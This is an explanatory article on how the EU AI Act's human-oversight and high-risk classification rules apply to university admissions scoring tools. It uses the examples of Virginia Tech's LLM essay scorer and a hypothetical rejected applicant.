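# Human oversight of admissions scores under the EU AI Act

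## How admissions scores are used and what the AI Act regulates

An admissions score is a number or rank that a statistical or machine-learning model gives to a school or university applicant. Admissions offices use these scores mostly because they receive more applications than their staff can comfortably read. In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) classes AI systems that help decide who gets a place as high-risk, so a university may use them only on certain conditions. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system and override it by disregarding or reversing its output in a given case. Researchers disagree about whether this requirement keeps human judgement in the decision once a model has scored every applicant.

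### What a score predicts

A scoring model learns from past applications whose outcomes the university knows. Developers give it the grades, courses and other details from each application, along with the outcome, and training finds the combinations that went with good outcomes. For a new application, the model returns a probability, which the admissions office may convert into a rank or a band. The meaning of that probability depends on which outcome the developers chose to predict.

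Many admissions models are trained to predict the admissions committee's past decisions. These are convenient to use because every former applicant has a decision within months of applying. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at a highly selective American university. It estimates the probability of admission from academic records and other information in the application, and staff see the result as a band from 1 to 10. A 10 means that the applicant resembles people the university admitted in the past, not that the applicant is predicted to do well as a student. If earlier committees undervalued applicants from certain schools, the model will tend to undervalue them too. Lee and colleagues warn that historical admissions data can carry structural disadvantage into a model in this way.

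The other common choice is degree completion. This is closer to what a university wants to know, but the data are worse. Students take years to finish or drop out. Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have fared, so the model has to extrapolate to people unlike those it was trained on.

The choice of what a score predicts matters for oversight, because a reviewer needs some idea of what would make a score wrong in order to spot an error. A prediction of the committee's decision is wrong if the committee would decide otherwise after reading the file today, and a reviewer can check that by reading the file. A reviewer can't check a prediction that an applicant will complete the program in the same way, because reading the file only gives them a second forecast, and it will take several years to learn which forecast was better.

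### Three uses of a score

Suppose 10,000 people apply for 1,000 places. The university can rank them by score and make offers to the top 1,000. The scores then determine who gets a place, and staff intervene only in exceptional cases.

A university can also use the score to choose which files to read. Staff might read the 3,000 highest-scoring files in full and give the other 7,000 a quick look or none. People then decide on every offer, but most rejections are based on the score. The computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin handled doctoral applications roughly this way.

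Staff can instead read all 10,000 files in full, with a score shown beside each. The university that Lee and colleagues studied used scores this way. It did not advance, eliminate or route anyone on the score alone, and its officers also weighed essays, recommendation letters and the applicant's background. This use can overlap with the previous one, because officers could read high-scoring files earlier or use the score to flag files that might otherwise get little attention. The order of reading matters when time runs short near the end of a pile.

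A university could say of all these arrangements that people make the final decisions, since even in the ranking case somebody signs the list. The arrangements differ in how much the person deciding could have found out about an applicant, and how much they could have changed the result.

### Virginia Tech's essay reader

Much of what admissions offices call AI involves no score. Lee and colleagues cite industry surveys in which roughly half of higher-education admissions offices already used AI tools by 2023, but the term "AI tools" is broad. Georgia Tech has software that reads transfer students' transcripts so staff don't have to type in each course. Virginia State University partly credited its record 2026 freshman class to AI that speeds up work on applications and identifies applicants who open the university's emails or ask questions, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia State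 University reports historic fall enrollment* (2026).

Virginia Tech, a public university in the same state, went further. In July 2025 it announced that a large language model would replace one of the two people who score each application essay (Virginia Tech, 2025). Previously, two people scored every essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Under the new system, a person and the model each score the essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. A team led by the psychologist Louis Hickman runs the research. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe the model's role as confirming the human reader's score. Only staff make the final admissions decisions.

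This score rates one part of the application. It does not predict admission or graduation, rank applicants, or serve as a cutoff. It does help sort the essays, because the gap between the two scores determines which ones a second person reads.

The university had received 57,622 first-year applications for about 7,000 places, 10.2 percent more than the year before. Juan Espinoza, who runs its enrolment, expected to send out decisions a month sooner and save at least 8,000 hours of reading, as Gecker reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (2025). Each applicant writes four short essays, or about 230,000 in total, and a human reader averages two minutes on each, so reading them all once takes around 7,700 hours. The projected saving is therefore about equal to the whole second human reading. It appears to assume that disagreements with the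 model would take no more staff time than disagreements between two human readers did.

Virginia Tech presented the narrower gap as a safeguard, and it may be one. But fewer essays could easily go to another person under a two-point gap between person and model than under the old four-point gap. A model that has learned from many readers' scores may predict a score close to their average, and one reader usually differs less from the average than from another individual reader.

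The first cycle is now over. Virginia Tech reported in October 2026 that its new first-year class of 7,495 students came from a record 58,052 applications. Those totals don't show the most useful figure, which is how often the model's score and the human reader's score differed by enough to bring in a second person.

### Involvement and oversight

The 8,000 hours measure human involvement, meaning how much of the reading and judging people do. They don't measure meaningful oversight, which requires a person with the information, time, competence and authority to detect a wrong output and change the outcome.

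Admissions staff can oversee a scoring model well while reading only a small share of the files. Suppose a model scores all 10,000 applicants, and experienced staff then read every file near the cut-off and a random sample from the bottom of the list, without seeing the scores. They have the power to reopen the list if they find something wrong. In another office, staff open every file with the score on the screen, have three minutes for each, and must write a justification whenever they depart from the score. They read every file but may do little more than confirm the scores. These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when available information shows that it is wrong.

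The difference between these two offices is easier to see in what reviewers did when the score was wrong, or at least arbitrary. Counts of files or hours will not show the difference, and may well make the wrong office look better.

Virginia Tech's system falls somewhere between the two. A person still reads every essay, and a second person reads it if the first reader and the model disagree widely. If the first reader and the model make the same mistake, no second person checks the essay. The old system of two human readers had this weakness too, but a model trained on the same office's past scoring is especially likely to repeat the habits of that office's readers.

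### Why the Act covers admissions

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. High-risk systems are the next level and are lawful if they meet the Act's requirements. Limited-risk systems mostly carry transparency duties, and the many remaining systems pose minimal or no risk.

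A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside certification under EU safety law, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. Admissions tools can qualify through Annex III. Point 3(a), which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page reproduces, covers systems intended "to determine access or admission" to educational institutions at all levels, or to assign people to them. Neighbouring entries cover systems for evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Not every tool in an admissions office falls under point 3(a), and Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that perform only minor tasks and do no profiling.

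The Commission lists education because these systems may determine a person's access to education and the course of their professional life. The Act's preamble also cites the risk that they perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The Commission points out that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular prediction, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect. Detecting it is difficult for rejected applicants because they usually see neither their own score nor anyone else's file.

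The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority. If a university licenses a scoring tool from a company, the company is the provider and the university is the deployer. A European university that built its own tool, as Virginia Tech did, would be both. American vendors can also be covered, because Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to anyone who places AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established.

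Broadly, the provider has to build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer has to put suitable people in charge of it. Oversight can fail if either falls short. Even a conscientious reviewer can do little with a score if the system provides no other information, or if there are only three minutes to review each file, however well designed the screen is.

### When the duties begin

These high-risk duties do not yet apply to admissions offices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for the uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and the Council passed it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. According to its preamble, the date was moved because technical standards, guidance and national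 supervisory authorities were late.

Under Article 111(2), if at least one unit of a given type and model was lawfully on the EU market or in service before a cut-off date, the provider can keep supplying that system without new obligations until its design changes significantly. A university may well retrain its admissions model each year on the latest applicants, and the amendment's preamble does not make clear whether retraining counts as such a change.

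The 2024 text of the Act separately required providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changed. The amendment's explanation of the grace period contains no new date. If "public authorities" includes state universities, the deadline for a scoring system that such a university already runs may be 2030.

The amendment also weakened a duty that was already in force. Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, including among the staff who would oversee the scores.

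The European Commission's guidance is still incomplete. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans further guidelines on what providers and deployers of these systems must do. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission intended to adopt the final version of the draft by the end of 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

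The EU's harmonised standards, which give providers that follow them a legal presumption that their systems comply, are further behind. Only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers will have to complete before they start using a listed system, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

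So no admissions system has yet operated under a binding Article 14 duty, and evidence on whether such a duty works must come from elsewhere. Some comes from American universities that use scores without a comparable duty. More comes from courts, child-welfare offices and laboratory experiments in which people check or act on an algorithm's output. This evidence is more informative about how reviewers behave when they see a score than about how a university would behave if a regulator could demand proof that its reviewers were doing their job.

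Readers of that evidence hold three views. Some think the duty can work, because reviewers who have the whole file, enough time and real authority do catch wrong scores, and the law can oblige universities to provide these conditions. Others think it makes oversight a formality, because a university can appoint a reviewer and keep the paperwork while the score still determines which applicants get serious attention. A third group thinks human overrides do more harm than good, because people are less consistent than a good model and their corrections can add more error and bias than they remove.

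## Which admissions tools the Act treats as high-risk

All three views matter only if the oversight duty applies to the tool, and for many tools in an admissions office it doesn't. The duty applies only if the tool is an AI system as the Act defines one, its intended purpose appears in Annex III, and the provider can't claim the Article 6(3) exemption for minor tasks. If any of these conditions isn't met, neither the provider nor the university has high-risk duties for the tool, and Article 14 doesn't require that anyone be able to override it.

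The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give the most detailed account of how this test applies to admissions. Even a final version will only be an interpretation, because the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the Act means. Secure Privacy still expects market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, to start from the guidelines. A provider that classifies its tool differently would need written reasons to defend the decision.

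### Is it an AI system?

Article 3(1), which the European Commission quotes in the draft, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions and recommendations. The system doesn't have to keep adapting after it goes into use, so a model whose training has ended can still qualify.

The word "infers" causes most of the difficulty. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. That excludes a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by grade average, because a person wrote the sorting rule, but it clearly doesn't exclude a large neural network trained on ten years of student records.

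Simple regression models fall between these two. In a logistic regression, the computer multiplies each input, such as the grade average or the number of maths courses, by a weight and adds the results to get a total, z. The predicted probability of completing the degree is then 1/(1 + e^−z). Once training has fixed the weights, staff could work out any applicant's score on a pocket calculator. But the weights were derived from the records of past students instead of being written down as a rule, and on a plain reading of Article 3(1), deriving them this way counts as inference.

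The Commission's separate 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system make this less certain. They exclude some simple systems from the definition on the ground that these do no more than basic data processing, and they mention linear and logistic regression in a passage on established methods of mathematical optimisation. It is far from obvious that this passage covers a model trained to predict how particular people will do at university, but a vendor whose completion score uses logistic regression could cite it. The 2026 draft doesn't resolve the question, because it repeats the legal definition and refers readers to the 2025 guidelines.

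Two documents give reason to doubt that the vendor would win. The Commission's 2026 draft includes the example of an "AI-enabled grade calculator" that computes a weighted average of a student's marks. The Commission exempts it as a minor task, which would be unnecessary if it were not an AI system, and a trained regression does more inference than a weighted average does. The example isn't conclusive, since it assumes that the calculator uses AI. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation also gives machine-learning systems that process structured data, such as tables of grades, their own code in a list of AI technologies. That list describes what certification bodies are competent to assess, so it is only indirect evidence about the definition of an AI system.

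Whether a product counts as an AI system matters because falling outside the definition is the easiest way to avoid the Act. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption has to document and register its claim, but a provider whose product isn't an AI system has to do neither. Excluding simple regressions would also be odd. A reviewer can question a regression with a dozen visible weights much more easily than a neural network, yet a university that chose the regression for that reason could have no oversight duty.

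### Is admission the intended purpose?

The European Commission interprets the entry on admissions, Annex III point 3(a), broadly. In its view, the entry covers systems that only assist with admission decisions and systems that assign students to a course within an institution they already attend. The institution can be public or private and teach at any level, from early childhood to adult education.

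"Intended" refers to the provider's intention. Under Article 3(12), the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation together establish what a system is for, and the provider has to classify it before putting it on the market or into service. A university can change the answer, however. Suppose a vendor sells a model that forecasts how many admitted students will enrol, so that the university can plan its housing. If the university starts using the forecasts to choose between applicants, it has changed the intended purpose, and under Article 25 it can take on the provider's obligations, as the Commission points out. (Tools with no single purpose, such as chatbots, raise further difficulties.)

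In the Commission's view, adding human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't affect whether Annex III covers it. At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, admissions officers read every file with a score beside it. Under the Act, that university's tool would be in the same category as one that made offers directly from a ranking.

A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by writing a human reviewer into the tool's instructions. The Commission expressly rules this out and treats human oversight as a requirement the Act places on high-risk systems. The amount of human involvement can support a claim for the exemption only by showing that the tool's own task is minor. It helps the provider's case if people do all the evaluating and the software only files the documents, but not if the software evaluates applicants and a person approves the result.

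This is probably the most useful part of the draft for oversight. Without it, a vendor could call any score "decision support", point to the person who signs the list, and avoid the rules meant to ensure that this person can oversee the score.

### The four exemptions

A tool with a listed purpose is exempt if it meets any one of the four conditions in Article 6(3) and does no profiling. It does not have to pass a further, general test of risk. The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also wants them read in light of the principle that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warned clients that the exemption could be narrower than many providers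 expect.

Narrow procedural tasks include changing the format of data, detecting duplicates, putting documents into fixed categories, and flagging incomplete forms so that staff can return them to applicants. According to the Commission, a system that makes value judgements, such as by labelling material "useful" or "less useful" to the reviewer, or by scoring or ranking it, does more than a narrow procedural task. An admissions score therefore can't qualify on this ground.

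A tool can also be exempt if it improves the result of a completed human activity. It may refine the work or point out mistakes, but it should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. Software that tidies the wording of a decision letter would qualify, but it is hard to think of a tool that would qualify if it affects who gets a place.

The exemption for detecting patterns in decisions gives software a more substantial role, letting it compare finished human assessments with earlier ones and flag those that look inconsistent. The draft sets three limits. People must first have completed every step of their assessment. The software must not derive criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new assessment. Nothing may change until a person has properly reviewed the case, looking at the original evidence as well as the flag.

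Virginia Tech is outside the EU and the Act does not appear to cover it, but if it did, the university's essay reader would probably not qualify for this exemption on the Commission's reading. A person scores every essay, the model's score is used to confirm that judgement, and a second person steps in if the two scores differ by more than two points. Although this resembles detecting deviations, the model also gives its own score to every essay. If it learned to do so from past readers' scores, it is proposing a new assessment based on criteria derived from earlier ones.

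The last exempt category is preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking, which add structure to the material before anyone assesses the applicant. The output can inform the reviewer if it is general, such as a reference to the relevant rules. If the system produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, the Commission considers its role decisive, and the task isn't preparatory.

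The Commission's draft also treats the modules of a scoring product as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. This prevents a vendor from splitting the product into separate modules for extracting grades, converting them to a common scale and combining them, then claiming an exemption for each. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed outputs of that kind. A transcript reader that fills in a database for staff to consult should keep its exemption, but the same reader connected directly to a ranking model probably would not.

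The table shows how the Commission treats its own admissions examples.

| Tool | Treatment in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates applications, transcripts and test scores for eligibility | High-risk | Its output can determine the admission decision |
| Assigns pupils to public schools by address, capacity, siblings and similar data | High-risk, no exemption possible | Profiling |
| Matches people to apprenticeships by education records and aptitude tests | High-risk, no exemption possible | Profiling |
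| Assesses scholarship eligibility from income, expenses and family size | High-risk | It determines access to education through funding |
| Indexes, translates and extracts data from application files | Exempt | Preparatory task |
| Sorts applications into groups such as undergraduate, graduate and international | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Reviews an admissions committee's past decisions for quality control | Exempt | Detects patterns in decisions |
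| Recommends degree programmes to school students | Not listed | It informs the student's own choice |
| Answers prospective students' questions about requirements | Not listed | It gives only general information |

### Can a tool evaluate applicants without profiling them?

An AI system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. An AI system's processing is always automated, and a system that reads applications will nearly always use personal data. Whether it profiles applicants therefore usually depends on what counts as evaluating personal aspects.

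The European Commission describes profiling as using information about people to place them in a category, particularly to predict things such as their ability to perform a task. Classifying people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it depends on the purpose. A completion score predicts someone's ability to perform a task, so it seems a clear case of profiling.

The draft is less clear about systems just below that level. The Commission's first example of a high-risk admissions tool is one that evaluates applications to determine eligibility. The Commission adds that the exemption could apply if such a system does no profiling and, for instance, only does preparatory work for the institution's own assessment. This suggests that some tools help to evaluate applicants without evaluating anything personal about them.

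It is hard to find an admissions tool that evaluates applicants without profiling them. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the Commission treats a school assignment system as profiling when it uses home addresses, catchment areas, available places and whether a sibling attends the school. It says the same of the apprenticeship tool, which applies predefined criteria such as minimum qualifications. If comparing a certificate with a fixed requirement counts as profiling, judging an applicant's academic record surely does too. The remaining tools check whether a file is complete or a document is in the right language, and they hardly evaluate the applicant.

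A vendor will probably read the same passage differently. It could argue that its software reports facts from the file, that staff do all the evaluation, and that the Commission has said such a system may be exempt. The Commission could prevent this argument by adding an example of an eligibility tool that does no profiling to the final version, or by removing the suggestion.

### Four tools put through the test

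A model that ranks applicants by predicted completion is high-risk, unless its provider succeeds with the argument about simple regression. Its purpose is on the list, and none of the exemptions fits. Ranking applicants is more than a narrow procedural task, producing a specific evaluation of each one is more than preparatory work, and there is no earlier human assessment for the model to improve or check. Even if an exemption did fit, it wouldn't apply, because the model profiles applicants.

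The same goes for a model that predicts the admissions committee's decision. It uses the applicant's characteristics to place the applicant in a band, which is close to the European Commission's description of profiling. A vendor might argue that the model profiles the committee instead, because it predicts the committee's behaviour, but the model would still not qualify for any of the four exemptions.

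A tool that only sorts files by programme is unlikely to be high-risk. The Commission gives a very similar tool as an example of a narrow procedural task. It sorts applications by the level of education applied for, using what the applicant has written and without judging suitability. If applicants pick the programme from a menu, the sorting is a database query and probably not AI. But if the software analyses an applicant's letter and selects another programme as a better fit for her, it is assigning her to a course, which point 3(a) covers.

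A tool that summarises essays is the hardest of the four to classify. The draft exempts text processing that puts application material into a usable format, and a vendor could reasonably describe a summary that way. But any summary leaves things out, so the software has in effect sorted the essay's sentences into useful and less useful. The Commission regards such sorting as a value judgement when the material bears on a decision. In its visa file example, software may index documents but must not hide any or suggest how credible they are.

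The classification should therefore depend on what the summary contains and how the provider intends staff to use it. A neutral list of topics, shown above the full essay, might count as preparatory. A paragraph describing the applicant as resilient and a natural leader evaluates personal aspects, so it is profiling and can't be exempt. A neutral summary that staff read instead of the essay is harder to classify. It contains no score or recommendation, but it can determine what the reviewer learns about the applicant. Under the preamble's test, as the Commission reports it, an exempt system must have no impact on the substance of the decision, and such a summary would often have difficulty meeting that requirement.

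Human involvement didn't matter for Annex III, but it matters here, because whether a summary is preparatory depends partly on whether the people using it are expected to read the original. A provider can write that expectation into the instructions, but staff with 200 essays to get through a day may not follow it.

A plain sort by grade average most likely falls outside the Act, because it follows a rule that people wrote. If the sort did count as an AI system, it would probably be high-risk. It assigns each applicant a rank, which the Commission does not consider a narrow procedural task. The exempt grade calculator, by contrast, computes an average for a teacher who then decides on the final evaluation. Ordering people by academic performance to decide who gets a place would probably also count as profiling, given how broadly the draft treats profiling in school assignment.

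So a university could reject 9,000 of its 10,000 applicants by grade average alone without any duty under Article 14. If it instead gave officers a model's score and had them read all 10,000 files, the full set of duties would apply. The rules differ because everyone can see how a grade sort works, and an applicant can check the result against her own transcript, while a trained model can make errors that nobody notices. But the Act's category doesn't measure how much a tool decides, so people aren't necessarily doing the judging when a tool lacks the high-risk label.

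It is less clear whether combining the two is high-risk. Suppose software reads scanned transcripts, converts foreign grades to the local scale and passes the averages to the plain sort. The sort is only a rule, but a misread grade moves an applicant up or down the list. The draft's provision on split systems covers several AI systems working together, and here there may be only one. Still, the transcript reader feeds an output that materially influences individual decisions, and the Commission says an exempt component must not do that. A cautious provider would treat the whole arrangement as high-risk.

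### The provider assesses itself

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, without needing an authority's prior approval. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and the European Commission expects the assessment to cover the intended purpose, the reason Annex III applies, the exemption claimed and the reason the system doesn't do profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can ask for the written assessment at any time, reclassify the system and order the provider to comply. It can also impose penalties if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to get around the rules.

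The provider has an interest in claiming that its tool is exempt, since a successful claim removes nearly all the work of compliance. Universities are a partial check on vendors, because the Commission encourages them to look up a product in the database before they buy it. But a university that licenses an exempt tool is also free of its own high-risk duties, so it has little reason to dispute the claim. If a university builds the tool itself, there is no separate buyer to check the claim.

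The 2026 amendment made these exemption claims a little harder to examine from outside. The European Union kept the duty to register exempt systems, describing registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But providers no longer have to submit two items required by the 2024 text, a short summary of their grounds for considering the system not to be high-risk and a list of the member states where it is available. A rejected applicant or a journalist may still learn from the database that a provider has claimed an exemption, but the reasoning is now in the provider's own file, where an authority can ask for it.

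This may not matter much for a ranking model, because an authority could reject a claim of exemption just by reading the product description. Wrong claims are most likely to go unnoticed for tools whose classification depends on detail, such as the essay summariser or the eligibility checker that supposedly does no profiling. An authority would have to examine sample outputs and ask how staff use them, and it will do so only if it already suspects a problem.

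## The case that the oversight duty can keep people in charge

Article 14 concerns what the people overseeing a system are able to do, such as noticing that a score is wrong and setting it aside. Defenders of the oversight duty can concede that it doesn't oblige a university to read any extra applications. The provider must prepare for this oversight before the tool goes into use, while the design is still easy to change. The university also has duties under Article 26, so neither can leave oversight to the other.

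Colonna (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, calls this approach "human-oversight-by-design". Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, wants the Act to fit education law much better, but the article explains the appeal of the approach through Lawrence Lessig's idea that computer code can control behaviour more efficiently than law because it can make some actions impossible. For example, an admissions officer can ignore a handbook that tells her to form her own view before looking at the score, but not software that hides the score until she has entered a rating.

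### What the provider must build in

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The 2026 amendment did not change any part of Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 with amended passages marked, and it marks none in this article.

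Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This covers risks from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of such misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour. This definition helps the defenders because any vendor can foresee that tired officers will stop opening low-scoring files in the last week before decisions go out. If the tool's intended use includes reading those files, the vendor has to plan for officers not reading them.

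Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14(3) lets the provider build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could design the system to hide the score until the officer has rated the applicant, or specify that university staff read fifty randomly chosen low-scoring files a week. A provider can apparently rely on the university's measures alone, in which case much of the oversight depends on the university.

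Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. With an admissions score, they would need to know which outcome the model predicts and for which applicants it had little training data.
2. Remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions this particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, as admissions scores do.
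3. Interpret the output correctly. If a completion score of 0.6 is well calibrated, about six in ten applicants with that score would finish the degree, which is different from scoring 60 percent on some scale of merit.
4. Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation or stop it, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. For a scoring tool, this might mean removing the scores from every screen and going back to reading without them, assuming the university still has enough readers.

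Article 14 requires that an admissions officer be able to tell which scores to distrust and have the power to override them. That power is of little use without the ability to spot doubtful scores. The article also treats automation bias as a foreseeable problem, so a provider can't assume that having a person review the scores is enough. But the provider only has to help overseers remain aware of the bias, not show that they resist it. Whether they do has to be tested in experiments.

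### What the university must do

The university learns how to oversee the tool from its instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, again with no amendments marked, these must state the tool's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, and foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. "When appropriate", they must report how well the tool performs for particular groups, which seems clearly appropriate for a tool that ranks applicants from different schools and countries.

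The provider's instructions have legal force because Article 26(1) requires a deployer to take appropriate measures to ensure that it follows them when using the system. A provider can therefore set a rule about how much of a file staff must read, although the Act itself does not. If the instructions require an officer to read the full file before rejecting an applicant, a university that makes no provision for this is breaching Article 26.

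This is probably the best answer to the complaint that the duty is too vague to enforce. But it depends on vendors writing demanding instructions for customers who are buying the tool to save time. A vendor might do so anyway, because strict instructions shift the blame to the university if something goes wrong.

Under Article 26(2), the university must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is stricter than the softened duty on AI literacy, which expressly doesn't require an organisation to guarantee any individual's level of literacy. The 2026 amendment left the stricter rule unchanged for overseers, such as an officer who can override a score, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms.

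The Act doesn't define "support" or mention time. A regulator could reasonably argue that an officer with three minutes per file lacks the necessary support, and the GDPR offers a precedent for reading a short provision this way. Its Article 22 restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Colonna, courts and data protection authorities have interpreted it as requiring trained reviewers who can change the outcome and don't approve it automatically. The authorities enforcing the AI Act may or may not be as demanding.

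The university must also monitor the tool as the instructions direct. If it has reason to think using the tool may put people's fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. It must immediately report any "serious incident", which includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination resulting from the tool's use could therefore qualify, even if no one is physically hurt.

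The 2026 amendment made it easier for universities to monitor their admissions tools for bias. Under the new Article 4a, deployers may process sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. The Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Subject to strict safeguards, a university can now use such data to check whether its tool gives disabled applicants unduly low scores, although Article 4a doesn't require it to.

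### One rejected applicant

Suppose a public university in the EU buys a newly developed completion score in 2028 and uses it to choose which 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants get a full reading. Ana applies with excellent grades from a school system in which 1 is the best mark. The tool treats 6 as the best mark and ranks her 8,400th.

Before selling the tool, the vendor must decide on the oversight measures, write the instructions, carry out a conformity assessment, register the tool and attach the CE marking to declare that the tool complies. The vendor would do the assessment itself, since outside certification bodies currently have a role only in biometrics, one of the areas listed in Annex III. A careful vendor would test the tool on foreign transcripts and show each original grade beside the converted one, but if the vendor is careless, it could miss the problem and still declare that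 the tool complies.

In autumn 2028 the university prepares to use the tool. If the university counts as a public authority, it must register its use, and it may not use the tool if it finds that the tool is missing from the EU database. The university must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before first use. This duty covers bodies governed by public law and private organisations providing public services, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education among those services.

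The assessment has to describe how and how often the university will use the tool, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them. A conscientious assessor would ask about applicants with foreign grades. The assessment also has to cover how the university will carry out human oversight and what it will do if those risks occur, including how people can complain. The university sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but the Act doesn't require it to wait for approval. It doesn't have to repeat the assessment each year, but it must update anything that has changed.

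Since the 2026 amendment to this article, the university can refer to relevant sections of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR may require, or copy them into its own assessment. This saves some writing, but the required contents are the same. The European Commission's *Article 27* page still shows the older wording, under which the university's assessment had to "complement" the data protection assessment.

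Ana applies in January 2029. Because the tool assists in a decision about her, Article 26(11) requires the university to inform her that she is subject to its use. The article doesn't specify when, and it doesn't entitle her to see her score. A sentence on the application form would probably be enough.

The tool ranks Ana in February, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to open her file. If an officer does open it, the mistake is fairly obvious from the transcript, and the officer must have the authority to disregard the score. If nobody does, monitoring may still reveal the error, because someone comparing results by country would find almost every applicant from Ana's school system near the bottom. The university would then have to consider suspending the tool, even in the middle of the admissions season with thousands of files unread, because the Act makes no exception for workload.

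Suppose nobody notices, and the university rejects Ana in April. She can ask for an explanation under Article 86, which the amendment also left unchanged, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a listed system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The university must give her a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

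If the university explained its decision honestly, Ana would learn that the ranking kept her file from being read in full and that her grades weighed heavily. Since her grades are excellent, she would have good reason to suspect a mistake. But Article 86 doesn't expressly entitle her to see the converted average, and it doesn't oblige the university to reconsider. BEUC, a consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. A letter saying only that "AI assisted our staff" would not meet that standard.

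Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, Article 86 therefore gives way to the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should matter most when an admissions officer makes the decision with the help of a score.

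Ana can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*). The authority must take her complaint into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 doesn't require it to rule on her rejection. Since the amendment, national bodies that enforce equality law can request documents on the tool through that authority if they need them for their own work. To get her place, Ana would still have to appeal through the university or go to court, and the Act leaves both routes open.

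She shouldn't wait too long to contest the decision. The university must keep the tool's logs, as far as it controls them, for a period appropriate to the tool's purpose and at least six months. If it keeps them for only six months, it could delete February's logs in August, before the term she hoped to attend begins. A regulator could argue that six months is too short for a decision that people may contest for longer.

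Apart from the notice in January, the Act gives Ana herself nothing until after her rejection. Before that, she depends on the vendor's testing and the university's monitoring, which is why defenders emphasize preparation so much.

Her case is simpler because the tool is new. For older tools covered by the grace period, the amended Article 111(2) keeps the 2030 deadline for those intended for public authorities and sets no final date for the rest.

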